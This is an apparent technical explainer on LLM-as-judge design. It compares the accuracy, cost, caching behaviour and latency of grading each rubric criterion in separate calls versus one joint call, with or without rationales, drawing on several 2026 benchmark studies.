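# Cost, Speed and Accuracy in LLM-as-Judge Design

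## What an LLM judge does and how its verdicts are checked

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares the outputs of AI models. Developers use one where no answer key exists. A summary or a piece of advice can be good in many ways, so a program cannot check it by matching strings, and human raters are slow and expensive. LLM judges' verdicts now help rank models on benchmarks and serve as rewards for training new ones.

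The designer of an LLM judge can send a separate request for each point on the grading list, ask for written reasons before each verdict, or request all the verdicts at once with no explanation. The first two methods use more tokens, cost more and take longer, and people who choose them usually do so because they believe the verdicts will be more accurate.

### One answer, from prompt to score

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing judges, includes a user's question about the comedian Chris Tucker's first film. The model Llama 3 70B answered "Friday" (1995), then added that this was not his debut and that the real one was "Panther" (1995). A human annotator looked it up and found "House Party 3" (1994).

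To have a model grade this answer, someone must write a judge prompt. The template in *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) has the usual parts: an introduction to the task, the criteria with their definitions, a list of steps to follow, the source material (here, the user's question), the output to be graded, and a form for the verdicts. The form matters because software has to read the verdicts out of the reply. When Mikhailov and colleagues asked twelve judges for five verdicts in one reply, only 76.9% of replies followed the requested format exactly. A more tolerant parser recovered 90.5% of the verdicts, and the rest counted as errors. The three judges that most often failed to return a readable verdict, all small models, also had the lowest scores, so part of what looks like poor judgment in a small model is a failure to fill in the form correctly.

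The criteria together make up the rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, allow three kinds: binary ones (met or unmet), ordered levels such as a 1–5 scale, and unordered categories. Each criterion carries a weight, and a negative weight penalises a fault. To get the total, the software adds the weights of the criteria that the judge marked as met, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. An invented rubric for the Tucker answer might run like this:

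| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right film | 3 | unmet | 0 |
| Addresses the question | 1 | met | 1 |
| Reads naturally | 1 | met | 1 |
| Contains nothing harmful | 1 | met | 1 |
| Contradicts itself | −2 | met | −2 |

The sum is 1 and the positive weights total 6, so the answer scores 1/6, or about 0.17. If the judge had missed the contradiction, the score would have been 0.5. A judge can also reach the right total by wrongly failing an answer on one criterion and wrongly passing it on another of equal weight, which is a good reason to check its verdict on each criterion. The framework also lets the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion, and the designer decides whether to leave that criterion out of the sum or deduct points.

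Instead of scoring one output by itself, a judge can compare two and pick the better one or declare a tie, as in *PRIMEAPE*. Its five criteria are relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In the Tucker example, the rival answer named "House Party 3", and the annotator preferred it on truthfulness and overall quality and marked the other three criteria as ties. Such a comparison does not show whether either answer is good enough to use. The practitioner's guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* recommends scoring for requirements that an output either meets or fails, such as faithfulness to a source, and comparison for subjective qualities such as tone or persuasiveness. In either format, the prompt may also include a reference answer written by an expert.

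### Two choices and four designs

A designer with a five-criterion rubric can put all five criteria into one request (a joint call) or send five requests, each containing the output and one criterion (separate calls). The usual argument for separate calls is that they prevent a halo effect, in which the judge's assessment of one quality influences its verdict on another.

The designer can also ask for the bare verdict or have the model reason first. Nothing in the one decision settles the other, so there are four designs, and Mikhailov and colleagues ran all of them on the same comparisons:

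| | Verdict only | Rationale, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint call** | 1 request; 5 verdict lines | 1 request; 5 short rationales, then 5 verdict lines |
| **Separate calls** | 5 requests; 1 verdict line each | 5 requests; 1 rationale and 1 verdict line each |

They kept the wording of the criteria and the form of the verdict fixed across the four, and asked for one or two sentences of rationale per criterion. Many comparisons of judge designs are less controlled. If a team moves from a joint call without rationales to separate calls with them, it cannot tell which of the two changes affected accuracy.

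Asking for only a verdict removes the visible rationale, but a current reasoning model still generates hidden reasoning tokens before it answers. A separate setting, often called reasoning effort, controls this hidden text, so a designer who deletes the request for a rationale may still pay for a good deal of reasoning.

Both ways of grouping criteria, one per prompt or all in one prompt, date from 2023. Until then, researchers mostly scored generated text by its word overlap with a human reference, which tracked human opinion poorly. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade summaries on one dimension per prompt and weighted each possible score by its probability. Their method is known for its "chain of thought", but this was a list of evaluation steps that the model wrote once, from the criteria, and the researchers pasted into every prompt. The form at the end asked for "scores ONLY", so the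 judge wrote no reasoning about the particular summary. Adding the steps raised the average rank correlation with human ratings only from 0.500 to 0.514. Two months later, Lin and Chen (2023), in *LLM-EVAL*, objected to the expense of multiple prompts and had one call return scores for content, grammar, relevance and appropriateness together. They compared this with other published methods but not with their own prompt split into four. Both papers matter now as the origin of the two designs. Their judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first generations of Claude and ChatGPT, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

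### Accuracy, kappa, macro-F1 and consistency

To check a judge, researchers collect human labels for a sample of outputs and count how often the judge's verdicts match them. Suppose human raters have marked 100 answers for factual correctness, passing 80 and failing 20. The judge passes 75 of the 80 answers the raters passed and 10 of the 20 they failed.

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the human label, which here is (75 + 10) out of 100, or 85%. That is only five percentage points higher than the 80% a judge would score by passing everything without reading it.

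*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the judge achieved. The human raters pass 80% of answers and the judge passes 85%, so two independent raters with those pass rates would agree on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71% of answers. The judge's agreement with the human raters is 14 points higher, out of a possible 29, which gives a kappa of 0.48. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For ordered scales, researchers often use a weighted version that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

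*Macro-F1* weights every label equally, however rare it is. Each label's F1 is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. For "fail", precision is the share of the judge's "fail" verdicts that were right (10 out of 15), and recall is the share of true failures the judge caught (10 out of 20), which gives an F1 of 0.57. The F1 for "pass" is 0.91, so macro-F1, the plain average of the two, is 0.74.

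| | Accuracy | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 85% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Passing everything | 80% | 0 | 0.44 |

In *PRIMEAPE*, most human labels for safety and truthfulness are ties, so a rule that always gives the most common label reaches 66.0% accuracy. Only one of the twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better, at 68.8%. On macro-F1, the same rule scores 28.3 out of 100 and nine judges beat it, so accuracy alone would understate how useful many of the judges are.

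Judges with nearly the same accuracy can have different kappas if their rates of chance agreement differ. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, the judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, for a kappa of 0.71. Rao and Callison-Burch report 87.0% for a judge of factual accuracy in chatbot replies, but a kappa of 0.642. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 54% in the first case and 64% in the second.

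When a judge compares two answers, researchers can also check its *consistency* without human labels by running each comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. Consistency is the percentage of comparisons in which the same answer wins both times or both verdicts are ties. The twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* averaged 64.8%, ranging from 31.1% for the small Qwen2.5-7B to 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. When a verdict changed, the judge had often chosen whichever answer came first. But Qwen3-32B changed about a third of its verdicts despite showing almost no net preference for either position.

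### Why agreement is not correctness

Consistency is weak evidence that a judge's verdicts are right. A judge that declares every comparison a tie is 100% consistent, and so is one that always picks the longer answer. Repeating a request to the same model can catch random errors, but it has the same weakness because systematic errors recur and so appear to be confirmed. Inconsistency does show that something is wrong, because two opposite verdicts cannot both be right.

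A persuasive rationale is poor evidence that a verdict is correct, because a judge can argue coherently for a wrong one. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the rationales that judges had written for verdicts that disagreed with the human label, without the question or the answers. The readers could infer the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the right one from 2%.

A second model is usually not an independent check on an LLM judge's verdicts. The five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.46 but with the human labels at only 0.28. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave a different one.

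If human labels contain a lot of random error, good judges will agree with each other more than with the labels. This could explain the result for *PRIMEAPE*, where a single annotator labelled each comparison and a second person reviewed it. It is a weaker explanation for the learners' essays in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). Four automatic judges agreed with one another at a weighted kappa of 0.38 and with the human labels at 0.18, while an individual human rater agreed with the other raters at 0.50. Since the human raters agreed with each other this much, random error in the labels is unlikely to be the main reason the judges scored the essays differently.

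### Noise in the human labels

How much people agree depends heavily on what they are rating. The nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) were close to unanimous, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items. He, Shan and colleagues re-examined three software-engineering benchmarks in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026). Six raters gave a commit message (a programmer's note on a code change) the same score in only 8.5% of cases when rating how well it described the change, and in 21% when rating how well it gave the reason. Nine students rating code readability reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23. Alpha is a measure related to kappa that handles any number of raters.

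A judge's kappa means little without the kappa between humans for comparison. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models give in to users who push back, two humans agreed at only 0.395 (on just 30 items), so the agreement of 0.405 to 0.469 between judge and human annotators is less weak than it looks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with people mostly on texts where people also disagree with each other, and interpreted this as a sign more of ambiguous texts or instructions than of model error.

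Ambiguous cases do not explain all of a judge's errors. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the judge's kappa was also close to the human figure on the hardest question, a choice among four categories (0.52 against 0.54). But when the two human annotators agreed with each other, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, so the similar kappas hid errors on cases that the annotators had found clear.

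Comparing a judge with human raters can also make the judge look better than it is, because researchers usually merge several ratings into one label, such as the median, and merging removes noise. Suppose six raters give 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge gives 3. The judge matches the median exactly, while only 3 of the 15 possible pairs of raters match, so the judge seems far better than any human. He and colleagues therefore take out one rater at a time and compare that rater with the median of the others. In this example, three of the six raters, those who gave a 3, match that median. With this fairer baseline, the best judge from each of the three original studies fell below the human raters overall, and three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent gain.

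Noisy labels matter less for comparing two designs on the same items. If a share *e* of the labels on a binary criterion is wrong, independently of the judge's mistakes, a judge with true accuracy *a* has a measured accuracy of *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*). With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%, and judges with true accuracies of 90% and 85% score 82% and 78%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, but the better design still scores higher. The formula doesn't hold if the judge and the human raters make the same mistakes, for instance because a confident tone misleads both. The label errors then favour whichever design shares the raters' weakness.

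## What a verdict costs in money and time

Language model providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and a token the model writes usually costs five or six times as much as one it reads. Separate calls cost more than a joint call because the judge reads the same instructions and output again for every criterion, but the cost rises much less than the number of calls does. Separate calls can return the verdicts sooner if they run at the same time.

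### The cost of ten criteria

The cost of grading one output depends on eight quantities. The example values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | criteria in the rubric | 10 |
| P | tokens of shared text: instructions, source material and the output to be graded | 3,000 |
| k | tokens in one criterion | 60 |
| r | reasoning tokens in one separate call | 300 |
| R | reasoning tokens in the joint call | 1,500 |
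| v | tokens in one verdict | 20 |
| a | price of an input token | $1 per million |
| b | price of an output token | $6 per million |

In a separate call the judge reads the shared text and one criterion, then writes some reasoning and one verdict. N such calls cost

N·a(P + k) + N·b(r + v).

In a joint call the judge reads the shared text once, together with all N criteria, and writes one stretch of reasoning followed by N verdicts. The cost is

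a(P + N·k) + b(R + N·v).

With the example values, the judge reads 30,600 tokens and writes 3,200 in the separate calls, which cost 4.98 cents. In the joint call, it reads 3,600 and writes 1,700, for 1.38 cents. Separate calls cost 3.6 times as much. The prices used here are roughly what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Luna, its low-priced model, before July 30, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut Luna's prices by about 80% that day. The ratio stayed at 3.6 because input and output prices fell by the same proportion.

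The separate calls use 8.5 times as many input tokens as the joint call but only 1.9 times as many output tokens. Output makes up 74% of the joint call's cost, so the overall cost ratio is closer to 1.9 than to 8.5.

R is the hardest value to guess in advance. The example assumes that a judge scoring ten criteria in one call writes half as much reasoning as it would across ten separate calls. If it wrote just as much (3,000 tokens), separate calls would cost only 2.2 times as much as the joint call. If it wrote only 300 tokens for the whole rubric, separate calls would cost 7.5 times as much.

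Writing a rationale of fifty output tokens per criterion adds 0.3 cents to the cost of either design, an increase of 22% for the joint call and 6% for the separate calls.

The comparison changes a good deal depending on whether the provider discounts repeated text (prompt caching) and whether the judge reasons. The table assumes cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price.

| Cost of grading 1,000 outputs | Separate calls | Joint calls | Ratio |
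|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, no caching | $49.80 | $13.80 | 3.6 |
| With reasoning, shared text cached | $25.50 | $13.80 | 1.85 |
| No reasoning, no caching | $31.80 | $4.80 | 6.6 |
| No reasoning, shared text cached | $7.50 | $4.80 | 1.56 |

With caching, the 3,000 shared tokens cost full price in the first separate call and a tenth of that in each of the other nine. Input for the ten calls then costs as much as 6,300 uncached tokens instead of 30,600, which is 1.75 times the joint call's input cost. Most of the remaining difference in total cost comes from the extra reasoning, which caching cannot reduce. Even if cached text were free, the ten calls would still cost 1.65 times as much as the joint call.

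Without reasoning, both designs produce the same 200 tokens of verdicts, and nearly all the cost is input. Separate calls are least efficient here if nothing is cached, because the judge reads the 3,000 shared tokens ten times and writes only 20 tokens each time. Caching cuts the cost of separate calls by 76%, compared with 49% when the judge reasons.

### What three judges cost on 5,003 verdicts

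Rao and Callison-Burch measured these costs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They mainly wanted to compare LLM judges with decision models, which write no text and cost far less, but they also ran every LLM judge in both separate and joint calls. The LLM judges were three low-priced models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each had to give 5,003 verdicts on 1,021 outputs from nine samples (called "panels" in the paper) of seven public benchmarks with human labels.

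Two panels use binary criteria, and on the other seven the judge rates most criteria on an ordered scale. The human label is the majority verdict or the raters' average rounded to the nearest level, except on the chemistry panel, where a teaching assistant graded the answers.

All judges received the same criterion texts, without worked examples, and had to give a short explanation with each verdict. The models ran at their default reasoning settings. The separate calls ran on September 19, 2026 and the joint calls eight days later. The researchers also sent the joint requests for 106 outputs a second time to see how many verdicts change when the request stays the same. They repeated the separate calls at high reasoning effort and with a more expensive model from each company.

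| Judge | Separate calls | Joint calls | Ratio | Ratio without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.82 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at list prices | $3.12 | $2.00 | 1.56 | 1.83 |

Separate calls outnumbered joint calls by 4.9 to 1 but cost less than twice as much in total. Caching explains only part of this. Without caching, Luna's separate calls would have cost $3.45 and its joint calls $1.46, a ratio of 2.36. Gemini's usage data showed no cached tokens in either design, and its separate calls still cost only 1.79 times as much as its joint calls.

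The main reason is that a judge has to write something about every criterion in either design. In joint calls, Luna's reasoning fell from about 100 tokens per criterion to 51, close to the halving assumed in the example. Gemini's fell from about 600 to 390 and DeepSeek's from about 790 to 520. The explanations and verdicts stayed about the same length, so total output fell by only 29% to 34%. Output was the larger part of every judge's bill. At list prices, it made up 56% of the bill for Luna's separate calls and 60% for Gemini's.

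Total input also fell by less than a factor of 4.9, to about a third, because a joint request contained about 1.6 times as many input tokens as a separate one. The joint request listed every criterion and needed longer instructions.

Gemini's figures show the effect of rubric length most clearly, because caching played no part in them.

| What the judge graded | Benchmark | Verdicts | Criteria per output | Gemini's cost, separate ÷ joint |
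|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies on health | HealthBench | 406 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Long answers to Reddit questions | LFQA | 360 | 3 | 1.63 |
| Assistant replies | HelpSteer2 | 360 | 4 | 2.01 |
| Dialogue replies (PersonaChat) | USR | 300 | 5 | 1.55 |
| Dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) | USR | 360 | 5 | 1.66 |
| Learners' essays | ELLIPSE | 1,548 | 6 | 1.75 |
| Chemistry answers | RiceChem | 819 | 6.8 | 2.10 |
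| Single dialogue turns | FED | 600 | 8 | 2.28 |
| Whole dialogues | FED | 250 | 10 | 2.47 |

Going from two criteria to ten multiplies the number of separate calls by five but less than doubles the cost ratio. A team that expects a ten-criterion rubric to cost ten times as much in separate calls will greatly overestimate the cost, at least with a judge that reasons. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test an LLM judge with reasoning switched off, where the formula suggests the ratio would be highest.

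DeepSeek's actual bills were $4.18 and $3.40, a ratio of only 1.23. The researchers used it through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of many hosting companies, and the joint calls went to a more expensive mix of hosts. The price list in their software was also misleading, since it put the joint calls at $0.91, less than half their cost at DeepSeek's own prices. To compare two designs, it is safer to multiply token counts by current prices than to use the bills or the software's estimates.

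### Current prices

The choice of model affects cost more than the choice between joint and separate calls. For the same verdicts, Gemini in joint calls cost six times as much as Luna in separate calls, partly because its tokens cost more and partly because it wrote about four times as many reasoning tokens.

The table gives list prices per million tokens in autumn 2026, from OpenAI's and Google's price pages, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* and Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. The last two columns apply these prices to the ten-criterion example, with reasoning and without caching.

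| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | 1,000 outputs, joint | 1,000 outputs, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $121.00 | $466.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $96.80 | $372.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $24.20 | $93.20 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 | $9.08 | $34.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $2.76 | $9.96 |
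| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $1.21 | $4.66 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $1.21 | $4.66 |

The most expensive model costs 100 times as much as the cheapest, and separate calls cost about four times as much as joint ones. The last two columns assume that every model writes the same number of tokens, which is unrealistic, as Gemini and Luna show. Google's price page lists output prices as "including thinking tokens", so hidden reasoning tokens cost as much as visible ones.

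Google will double its price for Gemini 3.7 Flash on January 1, 2027. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts longer than 100,000 tokens, which matters for a judge that reads long transcripts.

OpenAI and Google both charge half price for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the replies later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same discount for the slower "Flex" service and double the standard price for the fast mode. A batch discount applies equally to separate and joint calls, so it doesn't change the ratio between their costs, but it can make separate calls affordable. In the example, separate calls with batch prices and caching cost $12.75 per 1,000 outputs, slightly less than joint calls at the standard price, assuming the cache works as well in a batch as it does otherwise.

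### Getting the caching discount

When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, which depend only on the tokens before it. A provider can store the results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins exactly the same way. A change anywhere in the prompt prevents reuse of everything after it, according to OpenAI's caching guide.

The order of the prompt therefore matters a great deal for separate calls. If the output being graded comes before the criterion, all ten calls can share it in the cache, but if the criterion comes first, they share only the general instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch's software put the criterion first. Luna's cache supplied 80% of the input tokens in the separate calls, but nearly all of these were general instructions, and all but three calls were charged full price for the output being graded.

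Suppose 1,600 of the 3,000 shared tokens in the example are general instructions, already cached from earlier outputs, and the other 1,400 are the user's question and the answer. Separate calls then cost 2.9 times as much as a joint call if the criterion comes first and 1.95 times as much if it comes last.

For current models, OpenAI and Anthropic charge 1.25 times the normal input price to put text in the cache. Caching saves money after a single reuse. By OpenAI's calculation, using a text twice costs 1.35 times its normal price with caching and 2 times without, and using it ten times costs 2.15 times instead of 10. In the example, the surcharge raises the ratio only from 1.85 to 1.90.

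OpenAI adds a surcharge for writing text to the cache, so text that is cached but never reused costs more than it would with caching off. With Luna, OpenAI applied the surcharge to more than 99% of the input tokens that were not read from the cache, including outputs that could not be reused because of the prompt order.

A designer can put the parts of a prompt in the right order and still miss the caching discount, because the provider stores the prompt only up to a marked point, called a breakpoint. On GPT-5.6 and later models, the default breakpoint is at the end of the latest message. Anthropic's automatic setting puts it at the end of the last part of the prompt that can be cached. If that message or part contains the criterion, the stored text will not match the next call, which asks about a different criterion.

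A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, describes what looks like this problem. In the developer's tests, prompts that shared thousands of opening tokens but ended in different questions got no caching discount on GPT-5.6. The remedy is to place a cache breakpoint by hand between the output being judged and the criterion that follows it.

A prompt can be cached only if it has at least 1,024 tokens on GPT-5.6 and later, or 512 on the current Claude models. OpenAI calculates that if a text of at least 221 tokens is used in ten requests, lengthening it to 1,024 tokens so that it can be cached costs less than leaving it uncached. The extra instructions could change the verdicts, so the designer has to check the judge again after adding them.

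Separate calls sent at the same moment can also miss the cache. Anthropic warns that stored text becomes available only once the model has begun its first response. If all ten calls are sent together, the output is not yet in the cache, and the designer pays the full price for it plus the surcharge on every call. Sending one call and waiting for its response to begin before sending the other nine saves money but adds a delay. OpenAI offers a "prewarm" request, which stores the text without generating a reply, but the designer still has to wait for it to finish before sending the calls.

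The stored text also expires, by default after five minutes without use on Claude and after at least 30 minutes on recent OpenAI models. So it is better to ask about all the criteria for one output before moving on to the next than to judge every output on one criterion at a time.

High traffic can also cause cache misses. OpenAI keeps the stored text on individual machines, and above about 15 requests a minute some requests may go to a machine that does not have it. Luna still got most of its input from the cache at about 450 requests a minute on the learners' essays, but those requests all shared the same instructions, which every machine would soon have stored. When the judge needs an output for only ten calls, those calls are less likely to reach a machine that has stored it.

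### How long a verdict takes

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, because they are all known at the start. But it has to write its reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The latency of a judge that reasons therefore depends mainly on the length of its reply.

At 100 tokens a second, a judge takes 17 seconds to write the 1,700 tokens of the joint call in the example and 3.2 seconds to write the 320 tokens of one separate call. Ten separate calls take 32 seconds in sequence. In parallel, they take little more than 3.2 seconds, plus the time for reading the prompt and for the network. Parallel calls therefore cost more than the joint call but finish sooner. Without reasoning, they save less time, because the joint call needs only two seconds to write its ten verdicts.

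The total score isn't ready until the slowest call finishes. If one call in twenty stalls, 40% of outputs scored with ten calls will have at least one stalled call (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Long delays are common with some services. In Rao and Callison-Burch's joint calls on the seven panels with ordered scales, DeepSeek's median time per output ranged from 6.5 to 30.1 seconds across panels, but a tenth of the essays took more than two minutes. Luna's medians ranged from 4.0 to 6.6 seconds.

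Burleigh (2025), in *Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation*, compared the time a judge took to score all criteria in one call with the time it took using a separate call for each. The judge scored answers to questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. It rated each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and wrote step-by-step reasoning before each score. In the separate-call design, Burleigh's program made all six calls at once and waited for all six replies.

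| Median per answer | Six calls at once | One joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 2,751 | 807 |
| Output tokens | 1,270 | 518 |

The separate calls reduced latency by a median of 38%. They would have cost about 2.6 times as much if the output price were six times the input price.

Running six calls at once was not six times as fast as making one joint call, partly because the judge wrote about 212 tokens in each separate call and 518 in the joint call. Even if all six calls had been equally long, writing time would have fallen by only 59%. The wait for the slowest call and the fixed delay of any request probably account for the rest.

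The judge also wrote more than twice as much about each quality when that quality had its own call, so part of the extra cost came from longer reasoning. A joint call with equally long reasoning would have been slower, which would have increased the time saved by separate calls. On the other hand, Burleigh limited each separate reply to 256 tokens, which kept any single call from running long.

Burleigh did not name the judge model or check whether its scores were right. The experiment is good evidence that parallel calls save time, but the 38% figure comes from a test of one model with one prompt in early 2025.

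### Rate limits and large jobs

Parallel calls save time only within the provider's limits on how many requests and tokens a customer may send per minute, and separate calls reach both limits sooner than joint calls. For GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI allows customers in the lowest tier 500 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute. In the example, judging one output takes 33,800 tokens with ten separate calls and 5,300 with a joint call. If all these tokens count toward the limit, a customer in that tier can judge about 15 outputs a minute with separate calls, so 1,000 outputs would take at least 68 minutes. Joint calls would raise the rate to about 94 a minute and cut the minimum time to 11 minutes.

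The highest tier allows 30,000 requests and 180 million tokens a minute, and the request limit becomes the tighter of the two. A customer can grade 3,000 outputs a minute with separate calls or 30,000 with joint calls. So although separate calls can return the verdicts on one output sooner, they can take longer to finish a large job.

Rao and Callison-Burch do not compare the total running times of the two designs, because on most panels they ran more separate calls than joint calls at once. On the chemistry answers, they ran eight calls at once in both designs. Luna took 238 seconds for 819 separate calls and 144 seconds for 121 joint calls, so almost seven times as many calls took 1.65 times as long. Gemini's separate calls took 1.4 times as long as its joint calls. These ratios are rough because the separate calls ran at the same time as another panel's, and the joint calls ran eight days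 later.

Failed requests also add time, and a failed joint call loses all the verdicts on an output. DeepSeek lost nine verdicts to nine failed separate calls, but 24 to only five failed joint calls. To recover those 24, a designer has to pay for the whole rubric again.

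## Judging criteria in separate calls or in one

With a judge that reasons, scoring each criterion in a separate call usually costs less than twice as much as scoring them all in one call. Separate calls did not consistently improve accuracy when researchers compared the two designs on the same outputs. Some models judged worse when they were given the whole rubric at once, some judged better, and for most the difference was small. Separate calls still help when a team wants to know which qualities an output lacks, or when requests fail.

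### Why the grouping might matter

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch make separate calls the main design because of the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in human raters in 1920. An LLM judge with a halo effect might pass an answer on factual accuracy because it is fluent.

A second risk of joint calls is that earlier verdicts can influence later ones. The judge generates its fourth verdict with the first three already in its context, so if all three favour the same answer, the fourth is more likely to favour it too.

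Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Multi-Crit*, a benchmark for judges that read images as well as text. In their example, a user asked for the age of a man in a photograph, as a single ten-year bracket, and for a description of his hair. Response 1 gave "30s" but also mentioned "period attire". Response 2 gave "late 30s to early 40s". Human annotators preferred Response 1 for completeness and Response 2 for factual accuracy.

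In separate calls, the verdicts from OpenAI's o4-mini matched the annotators' on both criteria, and its rationale described the period clothing as invented. In a joint call, it chose Response 1 on both. Its rationale on factual accuracy did not mention the clothing and criticised Response 2's age range, which it had already counted against that response under completeness. It did this even though the prompt instructed it not to let one verdict influence another.

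Separate calls can also penalise one mistake several times, even when each verdict is defensible by itself, because a judge given only one criterion has no information about what the others cover. In the Chris Tucker example, the annotator called relevance a tie. A judge asked only about relevance might mark the answer down there as well as on truthfulness, on the grounds that the wrong film does not answer the question. A joint call at least shows the judge that truthfulness is assessed separately, though o4-mini counted the age range twice with both criteria in the prompt.

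### The order of the criteria

If earlier verdicts affect later ones, the order of the criteria should affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six open-weight models. The models scored stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, giving all the scores in one call, from 1 to 5, without explanations. The researchers rotated the criteria so that each appeared equally often in every position.

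A criterion's score depended on its position in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's average scores in its best and worst positions was 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and the dataset. The largest gap for any one criterion was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries. Swapping two criteria at random would usually change a score by less, because these gaps compare the best and worst positions.

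A shift in scores that affects every output equally does not change which output ranks first. It matters if a team sets a pass mark, or compares scores across criteria to decide whether its model is worse at coherence than at fluency. Moving a criterion changes both its place in the prompt and the verdicts that come before it, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two possible causes.

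To cancel the effect, Xu and colleagues averaged over twelve orders for each story and eight for each summary. This takes twice as many requests as separate calls, which have no order of criteria to correct. Balancing the orders raised the correlation with human ratings significantly in six of twelve combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.02 to 0.09, compared with repeating one fixed order the same number of times. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. A designer can therefore keep the cost of a single joint call and shuffle the criteria from one output to the next, which stops the order from favouring the same criterion every time but leaves the error in each score.

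Separate calls do not remove every order effect, because the same six judges also favoured score options at particular positions in the list when scoring a single criterion. When Xu and colleagues averaged over ten orders of the options instead of using one, the top-ranked candidate answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts.

### How well judges keep criteria apart

Xiong and colleagues built their benchmark from pairs of responses to questions about images. They mainly kept pairs for which the better response depended on the criterion, where a halo effect would cause errors. Nine doctoral students compared the responses one criterion at a time, with three students labelling each pair. The researchers kept a label only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third declared a tie. The benchmark has 1,000 labels on open-ended tasks, such as describing a picture, and 425 on reasoning tasks,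 such as mathematics puzzles.

Most of the experiments used separate calls, but four judges were also tested with joint calls. Both prompts included an instruction to give a justification before each verdict. In the table, "conflicts noticed" covers only the pairs for which human preferences differed between criteria. It is the share of those pairs for which the judge also gave opposite verdicts on at least one of the conflicting pairs of criteria.

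| Judge | Task | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, joint | Conflicts noticed, separate | Conflicts noticed, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Open-ended | 69.6% | 64.9% | 66.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning | 69.8% | 63.2% | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | Open-ended | 68.5% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 77.4% | 79.6% | 78.9% | 82.6% |
| o4-mini | Open-ended | 69.7% | 68.8% | 64.6% | 58.7% |
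| o4-mini | Reasoning | 80.9% | 75.6% | 83.5% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Open-ended | 63.7% | 67.1% | 66.5% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 73.1% | 71.0% | 75.9% | 56.9% |

Joint calls lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on both the reasoning and the open-ended tasks, and raised GPT-5's on both. Gemini and o4-mini lost accuracy on the reasoning tasks, while on the open-ended ones Gemini gained 3.4 points and o4-mini lost less than one. GPT-4o is the only one of the four that does not reason before it answers. The other three lost an average of only 0.1 points, but four models are too few to show that reasoning explains the difference.

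Judging the criteria in one call made the verdicts more alike in seven of the eight rows, which supports the halo argument even where accuracy did not fall. Gemini became more accurate on the open-ended tasks but detected fewer conflicts.

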